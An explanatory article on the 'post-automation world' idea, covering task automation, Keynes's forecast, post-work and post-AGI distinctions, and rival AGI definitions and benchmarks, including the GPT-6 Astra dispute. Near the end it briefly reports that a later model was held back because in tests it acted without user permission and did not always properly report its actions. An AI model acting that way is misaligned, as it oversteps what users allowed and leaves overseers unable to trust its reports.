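# The idea of a post-automation world: definitions, assumptions and criticisms

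## What is meant by a post-automation world

A post-automation world is one that is approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) and in which people have handed most of their cognitive work to AI systems. Cognitive work is work done mainly by thinking, such as reading, calculating, planning and deciding. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines it as human-level performance on all cognitive tasks, while *What Will Remain for People to Do* defines it as machines that outdo people at every economically useful cognitive task. The phrase "post-automation world" has no agreed author or standard wording, and many people who discuss the same idea speak of a post-AI or post-AGI society instead. *Post-automation* (Smith and Fressoli, 2021) uses the word differently, to mean the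 skills that grassroots groups build when they use automating technologies for their own purposes.

### Tasks and jobs

Economists use "automation" in a fairly narrow sense. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) defines it as equipment, robots, software or algorithms taking over tasks that people did before. A robot that takes over welding counts, but a better drill doesn't, because it only helps the worker drill faster.

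The unit of automation is the task, a piece of work such as matching an invoice to a payment. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer gives to one person. Splitting work finely lets people specialise, but coordinating the pieces costs money. The boundaries of a job are a compromise between specialisation and the cost of coordination, as *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) sets out, and they can move when the costs change.

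In a hypothetical example, five auditors check the accounts of mid-sized companies. Each audit consists of twenty tasks and takes the team 1,000 hours. AI then takes over eighteen of the tasks, including reading the contracts, matching invoices, recalculating depreciation and drafting the working papers. The auditors still question the finance director about entries that look wrong and sign the opinion, two tasks that have always taken 100 hours in total. AI has therefore automated 90 per cent of both the tasks and the hours, but it is still an open question what happens to the auditors.

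The auditors' job may shrink. If the firm wins no extra clients, 100 hours of human work remain where there were 1,000, and each auditor either works far less or has fewer colleagues. How far the job narrows depends on how closely its tasks are linked. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* summarises a model by Garicano, Li and Wu, who call a bundle of tasks weak when AI can take over one part and leave the rest to a person. A bundle can survive when its tasks strengthen one another. If an auditor has to read the invoices herself to question the finance director well, the firm has a reason to leave the invoices with her, even though AI could read them.

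Or the job may change. Somebody has to check what the AI produced, and if checking takes 150 hours, an audit needs 250 human hours in all. The auditor now reviews a whole audit instead of carrying out part of one. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this case formally. When AI runs a chain of consecutive tasks, the worker needs only the skill to verify the end of the chain, which makes broad jobs cheaper for the firm to sustain. AI doesn't always have this effect, which depends on how much skill and time it removes and how much coordination it leaves behind. If cheaper audits bring in four times as many clients, the firm needs 1,000 hours again. All five auditors keep their jobs, but most of their work is new to them.

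Or the job may disappear. A hundred hours of work scattered through the year may not justify a post. In that case, the partner who runs the firm takes over the questioning and signing, and the firm stops employing auditors. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes the same process, based on deployments across Indian industries. AI more commonly automates selected tasks than whole occupations, but a job can disappear afterwards if the tasks left to people are too few or too intermittent to sustain it.

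Technology also creates tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent. Because these figures compare groups, they leave out any gains that automation brought to all workers by raising productivity. They still make it hard to treat a count of automated tasks as a forecast of employment.

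### Two claims in one definition

The definition of a post-automation world combines the claim that the abilities of AI systems are moving towards AGI with the claim that people have handed cognitive functions to those systems. It is easy to infer the second from the first. *Politics must reckon with the looming end of work under AI* (2025), an opinion piece in The Strategist, starts from AGI being plausibly a few years away and concludes that human labour will lose nearly all its value, with some allowance for judges, politicians and carers. That may turn out to be right, but either claim can hold without the other, so the conclusion also needs an argument that people will let machines do what they are capable of.

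*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a process it calls cognitive industrialization, in which the thinking that today's systems can do becomes a commodity that is cheap, widely available and much the same from every supplier. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the paper, this process would happen even if the most advanced systems made no further breakthroughs. In the audit example, if AI never got beyond eighteen tasks but every firm in the country bought those eighteen at a low price, people would have handed over most of the thinking in an audit without AGI coming any nearer.

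The paper acknowledges that this scenario is limited, since many cognitive tasks might still need people and would become the economy's bottlenecks. AI that stops improving produces a post-automation state only in lines of work where it already does most of the tasks. An audit where it handles eighteen of twenty tasks would qualify, but a trade where it handles five would not.

In the opposite case, AI keeps improving but people keep the work. AI can do twelve of the audit tasks in one year, sixteen in the next, then nineteen. But the firm gives AI only three of them, because the law requires a qualified person to carry out the checks or the clients insist on one. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects delays of this kind, because institutions have to rebuild themselves around a new technology and the people in them are slow.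 He says the United States took forty years to distribute electricity in the best way. He expects AI to take less time than that, but a good deal more than the year or two that some people at the AI companies imagine.

Cowen also doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept. He accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum with no point at which AGI arrives. This is less of a problem for the idea of a post-automation world than for ideas that begin on the day AGI exists, because the definition requires only that the world be approaching AGI. But "approaching" then needs a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed endpoint. The natural one is the share of cognitive tasks that AI *can* do. The measure for the state of society is the share that AI *actually does*, which can lag behind for a long time.

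### Why "post" misleads

In a post-automation world, machines continue to take over tasks, possibly faster than before. Readers new to the term will probably think it means that automation is over, as "post-war" means that the war is over, but "post-industrial" is a better comparison because post-industrial countries still have factories.

In a post-automation world, human thinking is no longer the default way to get cognitive work done, as it was for most of history. Someone who wants a contract read or a sum checked gives it to a machine unless there is a reason to use a person, such as a legal requirement, a customer's preference, or a task the machine can't do.

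Calculating was once a job, and the electronic calculator automated it, as *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a study that measures how much remote work AI can automate, points out. The Strategist's claim that earlier inventions replaced muscle and organised manual labour, but never came close to automating the work of the brain, is therefore too strong. The better argument for novelty, also in *Remote Labor Index*, is that AI developers are trying to build general cognitive skills. People whose job was calculating could use their general skills in another job where the calculator was no use, but an AI that could automate all of today's remote work would probably be able to pick up new jobs as they appeared.

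New tasks have historically gone to people because only people were flexible enough to take them on, which is part of why workers displaced by machines could find other work. If AI were sufficiently general, machines might do new tasks from the start. Such AI was still a long way off in October 2025. AI agents could easily make simple web graphics that needed only code, but such work was a small share of all remote labour.

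### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

A well-known precursor of the idea is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), an essay against pessimism that the British economist John Maynard Keynes published during a depression. It popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", by which Keynes meant that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He thought this was temporary and predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, equivalent to steady growth of roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. People could then meet their basic needs with very little work, which they would share out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week to keep themselves content. He worried about how they would fill the rest of their time.

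Keynes attached two conditions to his forecasts, no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither held, but his income forecast still came true. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British output per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level. The average working week for men, spread over the whole year, fell from about 48 hours in 1931 to about 35 in 2011, still far above the fifteen hours Keynes predicted.

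Crafts counts hours over a lifetime. A twenty-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931, more than Keynes would have predicted on reasonable assumptions. Most of the gain comes in retirement, because people live much longer, and paying for that retirement is one reason they can't cut the working week to fifteen hours. Housework also accounts for a good part of the gain, and leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, less than Keynes might have supposed. Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* reports a similar pattern in Switzerland, where a full-time week is about 35 hours once holidays are counted, down from 47 in 1930, but a university student's expected working hours average only about 20 a week over his whole life.

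Some of the free time Keynes predicted has arrived, though not in the form he foresaw and not automatically. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) estimates that since 1800 the world has taken 35 to 40 per cent of its productivity gains as shorter hours and the rest as more output, and attributes a critical role in shortening hours to trade unions and workers' parties. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) estimates that people with jobs work an average of 43 hours a week worldwide, and attributes the differences between countries mainly to labour law, schooling and pensions, and only a small part to income. Keynes was right about growth, but he assumed that the change in how people live would follow from it. Anyone who infers a post-automation society from a forecast of AI abilities is making the same kind of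 assumption.

### AI in late 2026, and what the idea assumes

By late 2026 AI systems could write and repair software, prove new mathematical theorems and answer expert questions across most fields of knowledge. They also worked as agents, carrying out multi-step jobs with little supervision. Cowen, speaking that July, thought they were already better at knowing things than professors like himself. He mentioned a think tank that wanted to hire one person to do the work of a whole think tank with the help of agents, and guessed that this was probably already possible. In workplaces, though, AI was still mostly taking over selected tasks. The idea of a post-automation world therefore depends on further assumptions. Progress must continue at roughly its exponential pace, AI must speed up its own development, and present methods must be able to reach AGI without some missing idea. People must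 also hand over judgement as well as routine work, and firms must do so quickly enough for the change to show in the economy. The boldest versions add that AGI would leave people with little paid work, which Cowen doesn't believe.

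## How it differs from post-work, post-scarcity and post-AGI

"Post-work", "post-scarcity", "post-AGI" and "post-automation" are easily confused, but they need separate definitions because a country could end most paid work without any AI, or have AGI while everyone still went to work. Post-work concerns employment, and post-scarcity concerns goods. Post-AGI refers to the time after AGI is developed, and post-automation concerns whether people or machines do the thinking.

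### What each term adds and leaves out

In a post-work society, most people no longer live by paid employment. The term doesn't specify the cause, which could be machines taking the jobs or a government paying everyone enough to live on. *Post Work Socialism* (2022), an essay in the journal Catalyst, describes post-work as the political aim of freeing people from having to take a job through a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work).

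Scholars disagree about what counts as work. The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, defines it as activity that people perform for an economic reward, which includes a nanny's childcare but not a parent's. On this definition, a society could be post-work while some of its members still spent all day on unpaid cooking and nursing. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, count any activity that meets other people's needs, paid or unpaid. On their definition, a society becomes post-work only when technology has displaced most housework and volunteering too, which they don't expect soon. Even then, they think people would still have to do the emotional part of caring for others, and ought to share it equally.

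Post-scarcity is a condition in which basic material goods are available to everyone at almost no cost. Some things would stay scarce. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who both want the biggest yacht in the world. Economic growth cannot satisfy them both. The blogger daveshap, in *What do I mean when I say "Post-Labor Economics" anyways?*, rejects the term because land is finite. His objection rules out a world where nothing is scarce, but not one where basic goods are nearly free. Housing is a harder problem because everybody needs it. Daveshap estimates that labour makes up 30 to 50 per cent of the cost of building a house, so robots that built houses for free would remove half the cost at most, unless land and materials also became cheaper.

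Post-AGI describes the period after AGI exists, whatever becomes of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. AGI wouldn't make everything plentiful either. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, told Patel in *What remains scarce after AGI?* that services people value because a human provides them would stay scarce. Even Restrepo (2025), who models an economy in which AGI can perform all economically valuable work, accepts that people may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. The term also implies that AGI will arrive on a particular date, which Cowen doubts.

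A post-automation world does not depend on such a date. The term adds the handover of thinking to machines, but leaves out incomes, the price of goods and manual work. The five auditors who kept their jobs by serving four times as many clients could live in a post-automation world and still work full time and have mortgages.

### Bostrom's sequence

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to put these conditions in order. In it he supposes that advanced AI goes right and asks what people would live for. His earlier book, *Superintelligence*, was about what happens if it goes wrong.

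*Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a reader's review by Smith, sets out a sequence of five stages. The first is a society with better government and a better culture. The second is a post-scarcity utopia, in which resources are abundant but people still have to work to make use of them. The third is a post-work utopia, in which nobody has to sell their labour, though some may do so for status. The fourth is the post-instrumental condition, which Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes as one in which human effort isn't needed for any practical purpose. The last is a "plastic" utopia, in which people can reshape their own bodies and minds at will.

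Bill Gates illustrates the difference between a post-work and a post-instrumental world. He doesn't need to work, so he already lives in something like a post-work utopia, but he still has to brush his teeth and go to the gym. In a post-instrumental world, technology would clean his teeth and keep him fit without any effort from him.

People summarising the same book define these terms differently. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* uses "post-scarcity" for the stage at which technology can do all economically valuable work at almost no cost, which Smith would call post-work. The steps rank societies by how little people still have to do, which is a poor guide to the order in which changes will happen. For example, AI could take over most cognitive work while food and housing were still expensive.

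Bostrom uses the sequence to separate two kinds of redundancy. Shallow redundancy means that there are no jobs left for people. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom regards this as a fairly superficial problem. The solution is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy means that people don't need to make any effort. Someone without a job can still study a language or train for a race, but in a deeply redundant world, tiny robots would condition their muscles while they slept and an AI would write the language into their brain. Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape.

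He is still optimistic that life could contain intense pleasure and a far richer appreciation of beauty, and that people could give themselves what he calls artificial purpose. He gives the example of golf, where players could carry the ball to each hole but the rules forbid it, and without the rules there would be no game. People in a post-instrumental world would similarly have to forbid themselves from using AI.

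Artificial purpose won't satisfy anyone who thinks, as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz does, that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton thinks this reply is plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

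Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* argues that weightlifting would hardly be a sport if a computer could work out from each lifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift. But that would take near-perfect prediction. Chess has survived decades of computers that beat every human player, because nobody knows in advance which of two people will win.

Deep redundancy also requires technologies that a post-automation world doesn't need. If an audit firm delegates its cognitive work to AI, its employees still have to exercise to stay fit. Delegating cognitive work leads at most to shallow redundancy, and only if manual jobs disappear as well.

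### Danaher's case for ending work

Danaher (2019) goes further than most people who expect the end of work, because he wants it to come sooner. *Automation and Utopia* argues that work is bad for most people most of the time. Danaher accepts that many people enjoy their jobs, but he objects to the system in which those jobs exist. Taking a job is usually sensible for each person, but when everyone does it the result is bad for most workers, who put up with bosses' arbitrary power, insecure contracts and demands that take over their free time. He thinks technology is making all of this worse, for instance by making it easier to watch employees.

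Danaher admits that a reader could accept all of that and still conclude that governments should reform work. His case therefore also depends on the claim that life without work would be better. He argues that people would be free to pursue whatever they thought worthwhile, if something like a basic income kept them out of poverty.

He then raises a problem for his own argument. Machines able to end paid work would probably take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering too, and many people find their purpose in those activities. This is close to Bostrom's worry about deep redundancy, but it would arise earlier, because it requires only that machines be better than people at the things that matter most.

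Danaher considers two ways out. In what he calls the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to keep up with them. He thinks this is risky and might only return people to work. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people leave the world's practical problems largely to machines and spend their time on games, friends and family. By a game he means an activity in which people willingly accept unnecessary obstacles and whose result serves no larger purpose. Players can still develop real skill and make real friends.

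His evidence that human labour is becoming obsolete is weaker than his ethical arguments. He points out that about 40 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000. But people who left the land found other jobs, so the figures show only the decline of one kind of work.

The main disagreement about his ethics is whether people need others to depend on them. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns examine five benefits of work and conclude that people could get income, self-development, community and meaning elsewhere. The exception is contributing to society, which they regard as part of what work is, although they suggest that it might matter less in a post-work world. The philosopher Jean-Philippe Deranty, interviewed in Farsight's *Why We Shouldn’t Wish Work Away*, thinks societies need work partly because it holds communities together. Games could do some of that, as local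 football clubs do, but they couldn't give a retired nurse patients who depend on her.

### The post-AGI workshops

Bostrom and Danaher mostly describe an end state. According to Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the people Bostrom imagines already have total peace, vast wealth and permanent control of extremely able AI. A series of workshops that began in 2025 covers how a society might reach such a state and whether it could stay there.

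The first, "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", took place on 14 July 2025. An equilibrium here is a state of affairs that can last because nobody has both the power and a reason to upset it. The computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues organised the event with support from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. A second followed in San Diego that December, with sessions on economics, culture and governance, and a third in Berkeley in May 2026.

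The organisers of the San Diego workshop assumed that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control it or align it with their aims. They then asked what happens to economic power when machines can do essentially every important task, how culture develops when AI systems help to create it, and how people can stay involved in government when machines govern more efficiently. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement for the Berkeley workshop, put the political question more bluntly, asking how political systems can adapt when people are no longer necessary.

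These assumptions let economists and political scientists work on the question without first settling when AGI will arrive or whether it will be safe. They also make the results conditional, because the answers about taxes and welfare are of little use if people can't control advanced AI. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticises economists for a different assumption, that AGI will change some of the numbers in their models but leave the structure of society unchanged. The essay grants that this assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies, so its criticism depends on AGI being unlike them.

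Speakers at the first workshop disagreed about whether competition would let governments keep treating people well. Morgan MacInnes, presenting research he had done with Allan Dafoe, argued that states competing with one another can be pushed into mistreating the people they govern. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare. His result covers only two states, and the real world has many more.

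In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to be respected after AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Under that plan, people who could no longer earn wages would live on what they owned, for as long as somebody enforced their ownership.

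He didn't say humanity was doomed, and his judgement is one organiser's opinion after a single day. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists most of the recorded talks as between five and thirteen minutes long. He also wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, so the lack of a convincing plan may partly reflect how little work anyone has done on the question.

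*Infinite Potential*, by the American research organisation RAND, starts from a crisis instead of a lasting state. Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games in which former officials, business leaders and other experts responded to an emergency caused by AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could respond. Because the scenarios assumed a crisis, these warnings are poor evidence that one will happen, but better evidence that a society might fail before reaching an outcome that would have been stable.

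### Four cases

The four terms come apart in the following hypothetical cases.

| Case | Post-work | Post-scarcity | Post-AGI | Post-automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state lives on oil rents | Yes, for its citizens | No | No | No |
| AI can do every job, but the law reserves jobs for people | No | No | Yes | Depends on what the law reserves |
| AI does cognitive work, people do manual work | No | No | Depends on the definition of AGI | Yes |
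| Machines do everything, and people work by choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the oil state, the government sells oil abroad and pays every citizen enough to live on. Foreign workers run the wells and the hospitals. Most citizens have no job, but other people still make everything they buy. The citizens live on income from property, which is something like Duvenaud's fallback plan. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would weaken society's incentives to care about people. The oil state's government has a similarly weak incentive, because its revenue doesn't depend on its citizens' work. It may be generous anyway, but people without jobs can't go on strike if the payments stop.

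A country with AGI would be neither post-work nor post-scarcity if its laws reserved jobs for people. Everyone would still work, and prices would have to cover their wages, so basic goods wouldn't become almost free. The country could still be post-automation, depending on what the law required people to do. If a qualified person had to carry out every check in an audit, people would still do the thinking. If the law required only a human signature, AI could do nearly all the thinking while the auditor kept her salary, and the country would be post-automation with full employment.

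A world where AI has taken over cognitive work but no machine can lay bricks or clean a hospital ward is neither post-work nor post-scarcity, because people still have jobs and houses still cost money to build. Whether it is post-AGI depends on the definition. Foresight Institute's *2026 After AGI* workshop in Seoul defined AGI as AI that can do essentially everything a person can do from a computer, which would make this world post-AGI. Restrepo defines AGI as able to do all economically valuable work, including bricklaying, so by his definition this world is not post-AGI.

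All four terms apply when machines do everything and people work by choice. People can only work by choice if they could eat without working, so this case assumes that what the machines produce reaches everyone, which no technology guarantees. Some people might still take a wage for what they chose to do, and Danaher would call that work, but nobody would need the wage to live. People's redundancy would be shallow if machines did every job but people still had to exercise and study for themselves. It would be deep if machines also made exercise and study unnecessary, and any work people chose to do would then be a game.

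## What would count as artificial general intelligence

The Foresight Institute and Restrepo would disagree about whether a world where machines can think but humans still lay bricks has reached AGI. This disagreement also matters for the idea of a post-automation world, because a world can be approaching AGI only if people can say roughly what AGI is.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Most later writers dropped the comparison with the brain and defined the term by what a machine can do. They have measured this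 in four main ways: by the economic value of the work it can do, by the range and level of its skills, by a profile of its mental abilities, and by how efficiently it learns something new.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd takes this to mean that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

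This definition has the advantage that the economy already puts prices on work. Morris and colleagues, who developed their own framework at Google DeepMind, see two problems with it. Some abilities that most people would call intelligent, such as artistic creativity, don't have a clear price. The definition also seems to require that somebody actually use the AI. If an AI could do all twenty tasks of an audit but the law kept it out of audit firms, it would produce no economic value there, although its abilities would be the same as in a country that let it in. They therefore want a definition to be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

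In September 2025, OpenAI proposed GDPval, a test of valuable work. An AI and an experienced professional from one of 44 occupations do the same assignment, and judges compare the results without knowing who produced which. According to the news site Infobae, OpenAI's GPT-4o won or tied 12.4 per cent of these comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent about a year later, and GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 per cent in December 2025. The assignments are complete and well specified, so GDPval covers the "valuable work" part of the charter's definition but barely tests whether a system is "highly autonomous".

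### Breadth and level

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by generality, the range of tasks a system can do, and performance, how well it does them compared with adults who have the relevant skill. An AI's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

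A system's rating depends on its performance across most cognitive tasks, so a competent AGI may still be superhuman at a few. An AGI doesn't have to perform physical tasks, but it must be able to learn new skills and should ask a person for help when needed.

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" as of September 2023. It found no public system that qualified as "Competent AGI", the level it considers the best fit for most earlier definitions. It matched the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional AGI". On this reading, OpenAI's definition requires performance that one skilled adult in a hundred reaches, while most of the others require only that of the median skilled adult. People using different definitions could therefore agree on what a system can do but disagree on whether it is AGI.

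The scale is clearer about performance than about generality. According to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, found that existing tests still did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people.

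### A profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases these abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The paper derives ten abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

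GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, though both models are now out of date. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which means continuing to learn from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged" because the system is above human level at some things and below it at others.

A high total score can hide a serious gap. An AI with perfect marks in everything except long-term memory, which it lacked entirely, would score 90 per cent. That sounds close to AGI, yet the AI could not remember its work from one day to the next. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that audits rival definitions of AGI, makes the related criticism that although psychologists developed the underlying theory without AI in mind, the tests and weights were chosen for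 AI, and researchers should disclose this as a choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score measures human-level AI and doesn't directly predict automation. A well-educated adult can't do an audit without training, so an AI could score 100 per cent and still lack the specialist knowledge an audit requires. A firm could also automate eighteen audit tasks with a system that scored far below 100 per cent.

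### Learning something new

The computer scientist François Chollet thinks that skill at particular tasks is a poor measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it has had. A developer who can supply unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can make a machine excel at almost any chosen task, though it may be helpless at everything else. On this view, a chess computer's victories reflect the chess knowledge and practice its makers supplied rather than its intelligence.

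The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reserves the name AGI for a system that can learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the tests, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Counting actions shows how much experience players needed, not only whether they won.

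Chollet's definition could be made stricter still by counting as practice everything a language model has read before its first game, which is a large part of the internet. Joscha Bach, one of the early advocates of AGI, makes a similar objection in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people and would learn much better.

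### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" and suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". Although this doesn't make the claim false, both men's companies stood to gain from it.

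A week later the AGI Society, which promotes AGI research, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It pointed out that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It therefore compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Other tests include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, and a set of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The only evidence for Turing's game and the Lovelace Test came from earlier GPT models.

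The AGI Society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence about OpenAI's research, but it doesn't show that Astra could have solved the problem.

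Astra's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-3, where its score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, about twice the previous record of 30.2 per cent. With a "Provider Adapter", which uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory, it scored 99.9 per cent. These two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap is nearly as wide when both harnesses are tested at the maximum setting, where Astra scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

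OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Memory also seems to have mattered more than extra thinking for Astra, which, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". The article also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 with Sol's 7.8, because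 Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7, about eight times Sol's score.

Either score can be defended. People who play the games remember their thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter puts the model in a more similar position. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, where the model has to decide what to write down. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Even 62.7 may be better than most people would score, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. It had also said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

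The other definitions give less clear results. The case for Astra is probably strongest under "Levels of AGI". It solved 97.6 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer. But these scores don't rank Astra against skilled adults, so they can't show that it reaches their median on most cognitive tasks. Under the ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the obstacle is long-term memory. If Astra can't learn continually, as the Infobae article argues of present systems, it can't score more than 90 per cent.

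The evidence suggests that Astra does not meet OpenAI's own definition of artificial general intelligence. It completed 41.4 per cent of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests multistep business workflows. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it below GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of GDPval and gave both models 61 on its general index. Autonomy was also a problem. At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it sometimes acted without the user's permission and didn't always properly report what it had done.

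Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that it came with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did them badly. He regards generality and skill as separate, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark.

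### Is the concept too vague?

People who know the field well variously date AGI to several years ago, to September 2026 or to some point in the future. This disagreement makes Cowen's view that strong AI is "a continuum rather than a discrete point" look sensible. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) goes further and argues that a concept this contested shouldn't guide the field. The definitions it lists range from flexible intelligence about as reliable as a person's to AI that surpasses the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

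Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies with a comparison to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination gets vaguer as the driver approaches, but this doesn't show that the place is unreal. The direction is clear from New York, but an hour away the passengers can argue about whether a particular commuter town is part of the Bay Area.

The history of AI fits the comparison fairly well. Nobody needed a precise definition to see that Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, wasn't AGI. Hard cases appeared only when systems could do many different things. The arguments over Astra may therefore be a sign of how far AI has come, and they are poor evidence that the concept of AGI is empty.

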